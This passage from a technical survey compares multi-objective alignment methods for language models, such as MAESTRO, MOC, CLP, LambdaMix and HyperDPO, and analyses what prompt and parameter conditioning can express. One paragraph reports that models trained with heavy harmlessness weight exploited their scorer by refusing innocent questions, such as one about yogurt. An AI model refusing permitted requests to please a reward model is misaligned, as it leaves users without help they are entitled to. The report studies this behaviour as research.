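PPO adjusts a model according to the advantage, which measures how much better a response turned out than the model had reason to expect. MAESTRO has a small predictor for each objective, attached to the language model, that estimates the score in advance. Comparing the estimates with the actual scores gives m separate advantages, which the weights then combine:

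A = w₁A₁ + … + wₘAₘ

The language model is updated to

maximize the average of  min( zA, clip(z, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where z is the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability when the model generated the response. A positive A makes the token more likely and a negative A makes it less likely. The clipping removes any incentive to move z further than ε, here 0.2, beyond 1 in the favoured direction. This stops one batch of responses from changing the model too much. A KL penalty is also part of the reward.

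For example, suppose a response was more helpful than expected, with an advantage of 1.0, but less harmless, with an advantage of −0.5. If the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness are w = (0.8, 0.2), the combined advantage is 0.7 and training makes the response more likely, whereas weights of (0.2, 0.8) give −0.2 and make it less likely. The further the combined advantage is from zero, the more the response influences training. During training, MAESTRO also shifts its sampling distribution toward weights for which the model currently performs worst.

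On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, Llama 2 7B trained this way reached a hypervolume of 10.6 for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 6.6 for Rewards-in-Context. For humour and helpfulness, the hypervolumes were 8.9 and 4.5. Lee and colleagues then scored the same responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the front of Rewards-in-Context fell far behind those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. They conclude that a model trained to reproduce a reward model's scores becomes especially dependent on that reward model.

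But reinforcement learning can also exploit a scorer. On HH-RLHF, with most of the weight on harmlessness, the models compared refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the new harmlessness model penalized them.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, on Llama 2 7B with low-rank adapters. They rescaled the rewards as Gupta and colleagues had done and searched over the learning rate, β and the weight sampling distribution. The front stayed collapsed, with nearly the same scores for every w, even after four passes through the data. They argue that MO-ODPO can spread out the front only if the starting model already writes responses that differ on both objectives, since otherwise changing w never changes which response is preferred. They attribute the collapse to their setting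 and note that Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a different model.

That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. When Lee and colleagues compared responses from their supervised model on BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers ranked two responses the same way only 26% of the time. If the same is true of the pairs that MO-ODPO samples, the winner depends on w in most of them. But many of these comparisons may be close, and the DPO loss gives a narrow, perhaps accidental win the same label as a decisive one.

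Gupta and colleagues found their reinforcement-learning version less steerable than MO-ODPO, which trains on pairs, while Lee and colleagues found MAESTRO, which also uses reinforcement learning, more steerable than MO-ODPO. But MAESTRO differs from Gupta and colleagues' version in its algorithm, its prompt, the preference weights used in training and the underlying language model. Neither result shows that one kind of loss is better in general, and an operator who adopts either method should check that the responses change with w.

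### Making the results match the weights

The behaviour that earns the highest weighted sum can be lopsided. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. They trained separate agents on nine different weighted sums, and one resource tended to dominate the results even when the weights described a mixture. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), adds a constraint that the average rewards should resemble the weights themselves:

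MSE( R̄, w ) ≤ φ

Here R̄ is the vector of average rewards after normalization, MSE is the mean squared difference between its entries and those of w, and φ is a tolerance. Since no practical algorithm can enforce this for every w at once, He and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty:

maximize  c₁ w·J − c₂ max( 0, MSE(R̄, w) − φ ),  with c₁ + c₂ = 1

J contains one PPO objective per reward. The first term pushes up the weighted reward, and the second penalizes results that differ from w by more than the tolerance.

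The coefficients c₁ and c₂ change at every step. In principle, the algorithm chooses them to make the combined gradient as short as possible, because a known result in optimization guarantees that this direction improves both terms whenever some direction does. Computing separate gradients for billions of parameters would be too expensive, so MOC substitutes numbers that PPO has already produced:

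minimize over c₁ and c₂  ‖ c₁ Σⱼ wⱼAⱼ − c₂ Σⱼ (Rⱼ − wⱼ)Aⱼ ‖²

The second sum counts only while the constraint is violated, and an advantage counts as zero where PPO's clipping applies. This small problem has an exact solution, and He and colleagues show that the solution minimizes an upper bound on the original quantity. That makes it a reasonable substitute, but the guarantee does not carry over.

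Collecting the terms shows what the constraint does. While it is violated, the advantage for objective j is multiplied by

c₁wⱼ − c₂(Rⱼ − wⱼ)

instead of by wⱼ alone. He and colleagues normalize each reward as (r − mean)/(2 × standard deviation) + 1, using running values, so an average response scores 1 on every objective. Take w = (0.8, 0.2) for helpfulness and harmlessness, an average response, and c₁ = c₂ = 0.5. The multiplier is 0.3 for helpfulness and −0.3 for harmlessness. Training then actively lowers the harmlessness score, whereas a plain weighted sum would raise both, one more strongly than the other.

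In MOC, a weight acts partly as a reward target. On the normalized scale, a weight of 0.2 corresponds to a score 1.6 standard deviations below the running mean, and a weight of 1 corresponds only to the mean. This brings back some of the problems with targets, since a low weight can become a request for a bad score and the rewards that match w may not be attainable together. The consequences are milder than in SteerLM, because the constraint applies to averages over many prompts and the weighted reward always favors higher scores.

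He and colleagues tested MOC on Llama 2 7B with the HH-RLHF prompts and eleven weight vectors. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the results are in the same order as the weights. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness, while Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91. MOC's hypervolume was 14.2 against 6.7 on the first pair and 10.2 against 9.3 on the second. Separate MORLHF models for five weight vectors also achieved a perfect order, so the constraint is not necessary for correct ordering. It should also space the results further apart, and MOC's were the most widely spaced of the methods compared.

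### What the wording changes

The methods also differ in how they present the weights. MO-ODPO writes each objective's name followed by a decimal. MAESTRO gives percentages in an English sentence and explains the objectives. MOC puts a numbered marker before each weight and does not name objectives such as helpfulness or humour, so the model has to learn from the rewards what each marker refers to.

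The losses work the same way with any of these formats, since the rewards are computed outside the prompt. The wording affects how the model behaves at the start of training. A pretrained model already associates "harmless" with certain kinds of answer, which gives training something to build on, but it has no such associations with a marker. This advantage may be small, since the percentages had little effect on Lee and colleagues' base model before training. Comparing MOC with MAESTRO doesn't show how much words help, because the two methods also have different objectives and training weights.

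Lee and colleagues tested part of the wording by comparing MAESTRO's full prompt with one that kept the percentages but dropped the text after them. On BeaverTails, the shorter prompt gave a worse front for both pairs of objectives, mostly because the model no longer reached the extremes. The front worsened more for humour and helpfulness. They attribute this to a stronger conflict between those two objectives, but their own measurements suggest a weaker one, since the scorers for humour and helpfulness agreed on 36% of response pairs, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness.

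A likelier reason is that the word "humour" describes its reward badly. The humour scorer gives higher scores to short, casual replies than to long explanations, and the description in the full prompt instructs the model to be brief and casual and to ask quick questions. Someone who read only "80% humour" would probably try to write jokes. If this explanation is right, a description helps most when an objective's name does not match the behaviour its reward model favours. The test cannot confirm the explanation, because the deleted text also contained the instruction to follow the weights and to favour the larger one in a conflict.

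The rest of the input can also weaken the effect of a preference written as text. MAESTRO outperformed other methods most on BeaverTails, where the prompts are longer than in HH-RLHF. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt weakens the influence of the opening sentence, and that training directly on the reward helps preserve it. The two datasets also differ in many other ways, so a cleaner test would add irrelevant text to the same prompts and measure how much the span shrinks.

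## How do conditional language policies, adapter mixtures and hypernetworks turn weights into parameters?

Parameter-level methods avoid the problem of wording, because they use the preference weights w as numbers instead of text. In every layer it adapts, Panacea gives each objective one rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row, and w scales these matrices. It also has several shared components of the same kind, which stay the same for every w. Other methods let w change more of the model by giving each objective its own low-rank adapter or copy of whole layers, or by training a second network to compute parameters from w.

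### Averaging copies of the parameters

The Conditioned Language Policy framework (CLP), which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, splits a model's parameters into two sets. The model holds one set only once and uses it for every w. It holds the other set in m copies, one per objective, and averages them before it generates:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ

Here θᵢ is the copy for objective i. All the copies begin identical to the starting model, so w has no effect at first. They become different during training because w sets both the average and the reward.

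A short calculation shows how this works. Let g₁ be the change in the averaged parameters that would raise helpfulness fastest, and g₂ the change that would raise harmlessness fastest. When w weights the rewards, training pushes the averaged parameters along w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. By the chain rule, the helpfulness copy receives this push multiplied by its own share of the average:

w₁(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂)

The helpfulness copy's gradient is 0.64g₁ + 0.16g₂ at w = (0.8, 0.2) and 0.04g₁ + 0.16g₂ at w = (0.2, 0.8). Averaged over uniformly drawn weights, it is g₁/3 + g₂/6. The helpfulness copy therefore learns twice as much from helpfulness as from harmlessness, and the harmlessness copy does the reverse. These figures hold only at the start of training, while every w still gives the same model, but the tendency should persist.

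Rewarded Soups corresponds to sampling only the corners during training, where all the weight is on one reward, so the helpfulness copy is never trained on harmlessness. CLP's copies are less specialized, which fits the earlier finding that Rewarded Soups did better at the corners and worse between them.

Developers can choose which parameters to copy. Full CLP copies all of them. The attention-only variant copies the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. The last-layer variant copies only the final matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Because this step is a single matrix multiplication, averaging the matrices has the same effect as averaging the scores. Given the same preceding text, the earlier layers compute the same state whatever w is, and w changes only the matrix that converts that state into scores.

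Wang and colleagues compared the variants on XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries, using a T5 model with 220 million parameters. The three rewards measured overlap with a reference summary, factual consistency and general quality. The consistency reward favoured concise summaries and the other two favoured longer ones, so the objectives conflicted. Full and attention-only CLP produced wide, evenly spaced fronts, and both responded to w after 10,000 of the 90,000 training steps. The last-layer variant's results mostly clustered together.

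The attention-only variant was nearly as steerable as the full one but used about a fifth of the extra memory. With three objectives, it stores the equivalent of about 1.4 models instead of three. Wang and colleagues conclude that it matters where the copied parameters are in the model, as well as how many there are. These results are from 2024 and a small model, and Karouzos and Aletras's 2026 comparison with CLP used only CLP's prompting version.

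### Choosing the KL penalty after training

CLP can also let the user decide how far the model may drift from its starting point. Training then draws a number κ along with w and maximizes

(1 − κ) w·r(x, y) − κ log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Dividing by 1 − κ gives the usual objective with β = κ/(1 − κ). At κ = 1 only the penalty remains, and the best model is the starting model itself. To act on κ, CLP mixes the starting model's parameters θ₀ into the average:

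θ(w, κ) = (1 − q)(w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ) + qθ₀

The developer fixes in advance how the share q depends on κ. Because the preference weights sum to one, the change from θ₀ is (1 − q) Σᵢ wᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀). Raising q therefore shrinks this change without altering the balance between objectives.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a single reward, weighted 90% factual consistency and 10% overlap. As κ rose from 0.01 to 1, full and attention-only CLP moved smoothly from a heavily fine-tuned model back to the original. Both matched Decoding-time Realignment, which runs the original and fine-tuned models side by side and mixes their next-token scores. CLP was about twice as fast because it runs only one model.

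Mixing outputs does have a firmer theoretical basis. The earlier formula for the best possible model π* implies that if β becomes cβ, the new best model satisfies

log π*(cβ) = (1 − 1/c) log π₀ + (1/c) log π*(β) + constant

With c = 2, its log-probabilities lie halfway between those of the original and the fine-tuned model. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves a rule of this kind for models trained with DPO losses and uses it to adjust the penalty without retraining. No such rule covers averages of parameters, so CLP has to train its copies until their averages perform well.

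### One adapter per objective

Storing several copies of a layer is wasteful if the copies end up nearly alike. Dimitriadis and co-authors had built vision networks in 2023 with a full copy of the model for each task, a method called PaMaL, and found the copies to be similar. In a later method, PaLoRA, Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, replaced each copy with a low-rank adapter:

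W(w) = W₀ + (α/r)(w₁B₁A₁ + … + wₘBₘAₘ)

The same w also weights the tasks' losses. On Cityscapes, a set of street images, one network labeled every pixel and estimated depth. PaLoRA with r = 4 added 4.2% to the network's parameters and did slightly better on all four measures than PaMaL, which added 100%. On indoor scenes with three tasks, PaLoRA added 6.3%, compared with 200% for PaMaL, and was again better on every measure.

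In these experiments, Dimitriadis and colleagues trained W₀ from scratch along with the adapters instead of freezing it. Because W₀ is applied at full strength for every w, it can learn whatever all the tasks need. To test whether the adapters had specialized, the researchers tried weights that no user would request. On a digit-recognition dataset with two tasks, they used the setting (−1, 1), which subtracts the first adapter instead of adding it. Accuracy fell markedly on the first task and less on the second.

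PaLoRA also changes how training chooses w. Random draws can land near the same corner several times in a row, which starves the other tasks, or jump from one corner to another, which makes training unstable. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead run each batch with several evenly spaced vectors and move these outward as training proceeds. If a is one of the vectors and τ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, then

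wᵢ(τ) = aᵢ^(τ/Q) / Σⱼ aⱼ^(τ/Q)

At τ = 0 every exponent is zero, so all the weights are equal. With Q = 0.3, the vector a = (0.8, 0.2) gives w = (0.8, 0.2) when training is 30% complete and (0.99, 0.01) at the end. The aim is to learn what the tasks share before specializing. In the paper's tests, random sampling sometimes reached a high hypervolume but often left some settings dominated by others, while the fixed schedule kept the front in order more reliably.

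### Mixing adapters in online reinforcement learning

PaLoRA's experiments covered vision and robotics. In LambdaMix, Karouzos and Aletras apply its layer equation to language models. They freeze W₀ and train one rank-8 adapter for each of two objectives with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Because that average serves as the expected score, GRPO doesn't need the separate predictors of expected score that MAESTRO trains.

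Each update uses a single w. The model mixes its adapters accordingly and writes eight responses to each prompt. LambdaMix then standardizes each objective's scores within the group of eight:

r̃ᵢ = (rᵢ − μᵢ) / (σᵢ + ε)

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores on objective i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weighted sum w₁r̃₁ + w₂r̃₂ is standardized again over all 64 responses in the batch to give the advantage. The update uses PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

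The first standardization can reverse which response wins. Suppose that four responses have these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum at w = (0.2, 0.8) | Standardized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8.3 | 7.04 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.2 | 7.36 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.1 | 7.68 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.00 | −0.70 |

The user cares mostly about harmlessness, but the raw sum is highest for the most helpful response because helpfulness varies much more than harmlessness within this group. Standardization restores the user's priority. However, it gives up six points of helpfulness to gain 0.3 points of harmlessness, and that gain may only be noise in the reward model.

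The benefit of standardizing each reward depended on the task. Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with a version that skipped this step. Standardizing raised hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models they tested, for example from 0.848 to 0.874 on Qwen3.5-9B. When the models solved mathematics problems under formatting instructions, it helped two of the four. The mathematics and formatting scores already lay between 0 and 1, so there was less mismatch in units to correct. On a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal attributes while keeping the wording, standardizing lowered hypervolume on both models tested.

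LambdaMix uses PaLoRA's schedule with only four vectors: the two corners, the centre and one random draw. It cycles through them, one per update. Karouzos and Aletras add 0.00000001 to the zero in each corner vector so that the formula can start from equal weights. The first corner then gives (0.77, 0.23) after 10 of the 500 updates and (0.998, 0.002) after 50, so the gradual widening is mostly over within the first tenth of training. From then on, three in four updates use the centre or a vector almost exactly at a corner.

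### Why w has to set both the mixture and the reward

Karouzos and Aletras also trained three controls on Qwen3.5-9B, with the same architecture, data and training budget. One varied w in the adapter mixture but always weighted the rewards equally. Another varied the reward weights but always generated with an equal mixture. A third kept both equal throughout. They then tested every version at the same eleven mixtures on helpfulness and harmlessness:

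| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward (LambdaMix) | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward only | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying w only in the mixture or only in the reward gave about as much control as not varying it at all. The same pattern held on the other two tasks. In mathematics, for instance, the accuracy span was 0.287 for LambdaMix, 0.050 when only the mixture varied and 0.017 when only the reward varied.

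The calculation used above for CLP explains why. Each adapter receives the reward-weighted push multiplied by its share of the mixture. If the rewards always have equal weights, the helpfulness adapter receives w₁(g₁ + g₂)/2, which averages (g₁ + g₂)/4. If the mixture is always equal, it receives (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂)/2, which has the same average. The harmlessness adapter also receives (g₁ + g₂)/4 on average in both cases. Both adapters therefore learn much the same compromise, so changing their proportions has little effect. The small remaining spans probably come from the adapters' different random starting values and from noise, since the control that varied nothing had them too.

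The result is strong evidence that the mixing equation alone provides no control. An adapter becomes the "helpfulness adapter" only because its share of the mixture rises with helpfulness's share of the reward. Karouzos and Aletras leave open whether the mixture weights and reward weights have to match exactly. On this calculation, it should be enough for them to rise and fall together.

Hypervolume barely reflects how widely a method's scores vary. The control that varied nothing reached 94% of LambdaMix's hypervolume but only 6% of its helpfulness span. Karouzos and Aletras measure the area from a score of −9 on both objectives, far below any score the models produced, so a single good compromise between the two covers most of the area.

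### Networks that generate parameters

In the methods so far, a fixed formula combines a few sets of trained parameters. A hypernetwork learns the formula too. It takes w as input and outputs the parameters of another network. In 2021, Navon and colleagues applied hypernetworks to Pareto front learning, the search for one model that covers a whole front. During training, their Pareto HyperNetwork receives a randomly drawn w and generates all the parameters of a target network. The target network then processes the data, and the weighted loss trains the hypernetwork.

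The difficulty is that a hypernetwork can be much larger than the network it generates. If its last layer has 100 inputs, it needs 100 weights for every parameter it generates, or about 1.7 billion for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Generating the matrix in pieces with the same small network reduces this number. Even so, according to Dimitriadis and colleagues, a hypernetwork needs at least as many parameters as its target to match the target's expressiveness, which doubles the memory. They were promoting a competing method, PaLoRA, but the network sizes used in experiments support them. For scene understanding, Navon and colleagues used a hypernetwork with a target network of 0.37 million parameters, while PaLoRA's target network had more than 25 million.

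For a language model, a hypernetwork has to generate something much smaller than the full matrices. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, have theirs produce two vectors for each attention block, one that scales the block's output o and one that shifts it:

o′ = γ(z) · o + δ(z)

A standard attention block ends in a matrix multiplication, so the scaling is equivalent to rescaling the rows of that matrix. The vector z is computed from a few comparisons in which a user has chosen one of two responses, rather than from preference weights. One network encodes each comparison, and another turns the pooled encodings into z. This works without the user stating a number or the developer naming the objectives.

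Kobalczyk and colleagues trained Gemma 2B in this way on UltraFeedback, using simulated users who each always chose the more helpful response or always chose the more honest one. They kept only pairs on which the two kinds of user disagreed. A model trained on the mixed choices without z predicted them with an average accuracy of 50%, which is chance level, while the conditioned model improved as it saw more of a user's comparisons. A prediction counted as correct if the preferred response had the larger rise in probability relative to the starting model. Kobalczyk and colleagues did not score newly written responses, and they describe the scaling operation as a prototype.

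Comparisons can also be uninformative. If a response is both more helpful and more honest than its rival, choosing it reveals nothing about which kind of user made the choice. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculate the error of the best possible guess from one comparison, for normally distributed scores with correlation ρ:

error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The error is zero when the scores are perfectly opposed, 25% when they are unrelated, about 35% at a correlation of 0.6 and 50% when they always agree. A stated w avoids this uncertainty, but only for users who can express what they want as weights. In a further experiment, the simulated users chose by a weighted sum of helpfulness and honesty, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A reward model conditioned on their comparisons became more accurate across the whole range of weights as the number of comparisons grew, so in effect it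 inferred w from their choices. Kobalczyk and colleagues did not repeat this test with a language model.

### A prefix computed from the weights

In HyperDPO, the language model receives w through its input, and no other network generates its layers. Ren and colleagues later retitled the work COS-DPO, for "conditioned one-shot", which therefore describes it better.

A transformer converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before its first layer. Ren and colleagues put eight extra trainable vectors in front of the user's prompt. Small networks turn w into two thin matrices, L(w) and R(w), whose product is a mask of the same size as the block of extra vectors P. The model multiplies the two entry by entry:

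P(w) = P ⊙ L(w)R(w)

The prompt follows the prefix as usual. The model also has ordinary low-rank adapters, which stay the same for every w. The method falls between conditioning in the prompt and conditioning in the parameters. Like a parameter-level method, it uses a trained function to compute the prefix from w, and nearby weights give nearby prefixes. But as with a written instruction, w affects the output only through the model's input.

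Training draws w from a Dirichlet distribution and minimizes a weighted sum of DPO losses, one per objective. This treats disagreement differently from MO-ODPO, where the weighted reward picks one winner. Suppose that response A is more helpful and response B more harmless. At w = (0.8, 0.2) the loss for this pair is

−0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d)

where d measures how far the model has shifted towards A and away from B. The minimum is at σ(d) = 0.8. At (0.6, 0.4) it is at 0.6, so the model should shift less. Each weight vector has its own target even though A is on the same side of the comparison in both cases, whereas MO-ODPO might give both weight vectors the same label.

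Ren and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose response pairs have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-2, the method reached a hypervolume of 0.194, compared with 0.177 for models trained separately for each of eleven weight vectors and 0.184 for averaged specialists. With a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, it practically tied with the separate models, at 0.1689 to 0.1687, and beat the averaged specialists' 0.143. It took about an eleventh of the separate models' training time. These hypervolumes measure how closely the models' probabilities fit the preference labels, not whether the text the model writes changes with w.

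### Conditioning a reward model instead

PARM (2025) leaves the language model alone. As Karouzos and Aletras describe it, a single reward model conditioned on the preferences guides a frozen language model while it generates. The preference weights change the guide's parameters through a bilinear adapter:

W(w) = W₀ + B M(w) A

M(w) is a small square matrix that depends on w. Panacea has a diagonal matrix in this position, so each weight scales one fixed pairing of an input direction with an output direction. A full matrix can also connect different input and output directions as w changes. LambdaMix's mixture has the same form if we place its thin matrices side by side, which makes M(w) diagonal with each weight repeated r times. In practice, PARM needs the reward model's guidance throughout generation, while LambdaMix needs no reward model after training.

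### The functional forms compared

Most of these methods make the parameters an affine function of the preference weights w, meaning a constant plus a sum of fixed parts weighted by w. The parameters at the two corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), therefore determine the parameters at every other setting. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the parameters lie exactly halfway between those at the corners, although the model's behaviour need not.

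The methods differ in how much they restrict each objective's part. A rank-one part responds to one direction in a layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. A rank-r part can use up to r of each, and a full copy of the matrix has no such limit. A hypernetwork's output need not be affine in w, so it can also follow a curved path between the corners. In the table, C stands for changes that are the same for every w, uᵢ and vᵢ for Panacea's columns and rows, and h for a hypernetwork.

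| Form | Method | Parameters as a function of w |
|---|---|---|
| Affine, rank one per objective | Panacea | W₀ + C + s(w₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + wₘuₘvₘᵀ) |
| Affine, rank up to r per objective | PaLoRA, LambdaMix | W₀ + (α/r)(w₁B₁A₁ + … + wₘBₘAₘ) |
| Rank up to r in total, affine if M is | PARM (in the reward model) | W₀ + B M(w) A |
| Affine, full rank, in the copied layers | CLP, Rewarded Soups | w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ |
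| Non-linear, all parameters | Pareto HyperNetwork | h(w) |
| Non-linear, input prefix only | HyperDPO / COS-DPO | P ⊙ L(w)R(w) |
| Non-linear, but in a user's comparisons instead of w | Kobalczyk and colleagues' modulation network | Scale γ(z) and shift δ(z) for each attention block |

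## Which route can represent more trade-offs in principle?

Both routes can come close to the best model for every set of preference weights w, provided the network is large enough and training can adjust it to those weights. The clearest limits apply to prompts given to a frozen model and to parameter-level methods that change only the last layer. To see why, we first work out what the best model for a given w looks like.

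### The best model for given weights

Take a single prompt x and leave it out of the notation. With a KL penalty, training looks for the response probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ_y π(y) [ w·r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

The solution is the formula given earlier for the best possible model:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( w·r(y) / β ) / Z

We can check this by taking logarithms, which gives w·r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

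β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best model. Any other model falls short of it by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). Wang and colleagues use this identity in their theory of CLP.

The logarithm of π* is log π₀(y) + w·r(y)/β − log Z. Apart from constants, then, the best model's log-probabilities, or logits, are linear in w. Because the weights sum to one, we can also write them in terms of the best models for each objective alone:

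log π*(y) = w₁ log π*₁(y) + … + wₘ log π*ₘ(y) + constant

Suppose a model can give three responses, all equally likely at the start. Response A has rewards (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.6), and β is 0.1.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at w = (1, 0) | 0.982 | 0.00004 | 0.018 |
| Best at w = (0, 1) | 0.00004 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Best at w = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
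| Average of the two corner models' logits | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| Average of the two corner models' probabilities | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.018 |

Averaging the logits reproduces the best compromise exactly. C is unlikely under both specialists, but A and B are each almost impossible under one of them, and averaging logits penalizes that heavily. Averaging probabilities is equivalent to choosing a specialist at random for each answer, so C stays as rare as it was.

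### When the specialists are enough

This result requires perfect specialists. Suppose that each one gives C a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.018 and moves the difference to its most probable response. Each specialist's own objective falls by only 0.002, from 0.892. But the averaged logits now give C a probability of 0.007 instead of 0.576, and the objective at equal weights falls by 0.081, from 0.545. Training a specialist therefore does little to correct its probability for C, although the mixture depends on it.

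Wang and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of damage for two rewards. If each specialist is within ε of the best score on its own objective, the logit mixture's shortfall at w is at most of the order of

ε · ( w₁K₁^w₂ + w₂K₂^w₁ + 1/p² )

K₁ is the largest factor by which any response is more likely under the first specialist than under the second, K₂ is the same with the specialists reversed, and p is the smallest probability that either specialist gives to a response of interest. Mixing is therefore safe when both specialists are nearly perfect and each gives reasonable probability to any response the other might write.

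The bound is more useful for showing what matters than for its numerical value. In the three-response example, K₁ and K₂ are both about 22,000, and 1/p² is about 500 million. In practice, there are far more possible responses, and each is far less likely.

If the specialists give C no probability at all, no average of their probabilities or logits can recover it. Wang and colleagues' counterexample has three responses, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and no KL penalty. The best specialist for the first reward always chooses the first response, and the best specialist for the second reward always chooses the second. At equal weights, the best model always chooses the third. In an experiment on this problem, CLP eventually found the third response, but Rewarded Soups did not. Rewarded Soups averages parameters, which the theorem doesn't cover, but Wang and colleagues consider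 the two kinds of averaging similar enough for the analysis to be useful. CLP's advantage here comes from training at intermediate weights, so a prompt-conditioned model trained on them has the same opportunity to discover C.

### What affine parameters can express

The linear formula applies to whole responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Suppose that A and B begin with the same word and C begins with another. Both specialists choose the shared first word with probability 0.982, so averaging their next-token logits leaves that probability at 0.982. This nearly rules out C before A and B diverge, leaving it at 0.018 again, even though both specialists are perfect. Lee and colleagues accordingly describe Multi-Objective Decoding, which mixes specialists' next-token distributions, as an approximation to the best model for the weighted reward.

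The same example shows a limit of CLP's last-layer variant, in which the next-token logits are affine in w for a given preceding text. The best model's log-odds for C's first word against the shared one are −4.0 at both corners and +0.3 at equal weights. An affine function with the same value at both corners has that value everywhere between them, so no choice of last-layer matrices can match the best model at all three settings. When Wang and colleagues moved to a model with 3 billion parameters, the last-layer variant's results collapsed into a small region, and they suggest that a representational bottleneck is the likely reason.

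Other parameter-level methods avoid this limit because they change earlier layers. If two successive matrices are each affine in w, their product contains terms such as w₁w₂, which is zero at both corners and largest halfway between them. Log-odds of −4.0 + 17.2w₁w₂ would match the best model at all three settings, although not exactly elsewhere. The non-linear operations between layers allow other relationships too. The affine forms in the earlier table of methods therefore describe how the parameters vary with w, but don't restrict the text in the same way.

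A network's output can depend on w in complicated ways even when its parameters are affine in w. As an idealized case, suppose that the first layer's bias, a vector it adds to its result, is b₀ + w₁b₁ + … + wₘbₘ. The layer then behaves exactly as if w were an extra input. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function of its inputs, so this one can approximate any continuous dependence on w. But the argument assumes that training can set all of the network's parameters, so it does not cover a frozen model with thin adapters, where the rank and position of the adapters limit what w can change.

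A hypernetwork is useful when the part it generates is small. If it generated the last layer, it could produce −4.0 at the corners and +0.3 in the middle without relying on later layers to turn a linear change into a non-linear one. The extra flexibility may add little in a deep model with many non-linear layers after the conditioned ones.

### What a prompt can express

Putting w in the prompt changes no parameters, but w still enters the computation through attention. At each position in the text, the model computes a query vector q and compares it with the key vector k of every position that position can attend to. It then averages those positions' value vectors, weighting each vector in proportion to exp(q·k).

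Suppose we put a prefix P, such as a sentence about preferences, in front of the content C. Let Z(P) and Z(C) be the sums of exp(q·k) over each part. One attention head's output becomes

(1 − λ) · (output without the prefix) + λ · (weighted average of the prefix's values),  with λ = Z(P) / (Z(P) + Z(C))

If the prefix takes half of the attention, three content tokens with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 drop to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, but their ratios stay the same. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the prefix as a gate for this reason.

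Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) used this property as the basis for a theory of what prompting and prefix-tuning can do, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* In prefix-tuning, developers freeze the model and train only the prefix vectors. They concluded that both methods are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, even with the same number of trainable parameters, and cannot learn tasks that need new attention patterns.

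The fixed ratios hold only within a layer, as *A Categorical Atlas* points out. A prefix in a lower layer changes the states from which higher layers compute their queries, keys and values. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix-tuning changed language models' attention patterns considerably in experiments but still performed badly, and concludes that fixed attention is not the cause. The two findings are probably compatible, because a layer's own prefix can leave its attention ratios fixed while prefixes in lower layers change them.

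Other proofs also concern models that stay fixed:

- *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a two-example dataset that a single-layer transformer with fixed parameters cannot memorize through prompt tuning, however many prompt vectors there are. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calls one of the assumptions especially strong. It requires the value matrix to have full rank, whereas a head in BERT-Base, a common early language model, has a value matrix of rank 64 in a space of 768 dimensions.
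- *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict the flips of coins whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. No prefix makes it an optimal predictor for a choice between two particular coins. Any run of flips leaves such a predictor with one most likely bias and less belief in values further away, while the new task calls for two separate peaks. Trainable prefix vectors improved its predictions but did not remove the limit. Changing the parameters can alter how the network updates its state.
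- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, consider prompts made of ordinary text. They prove that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can reach every possible set of answers through a prompt of manageable length. They also prove that finding the best such prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

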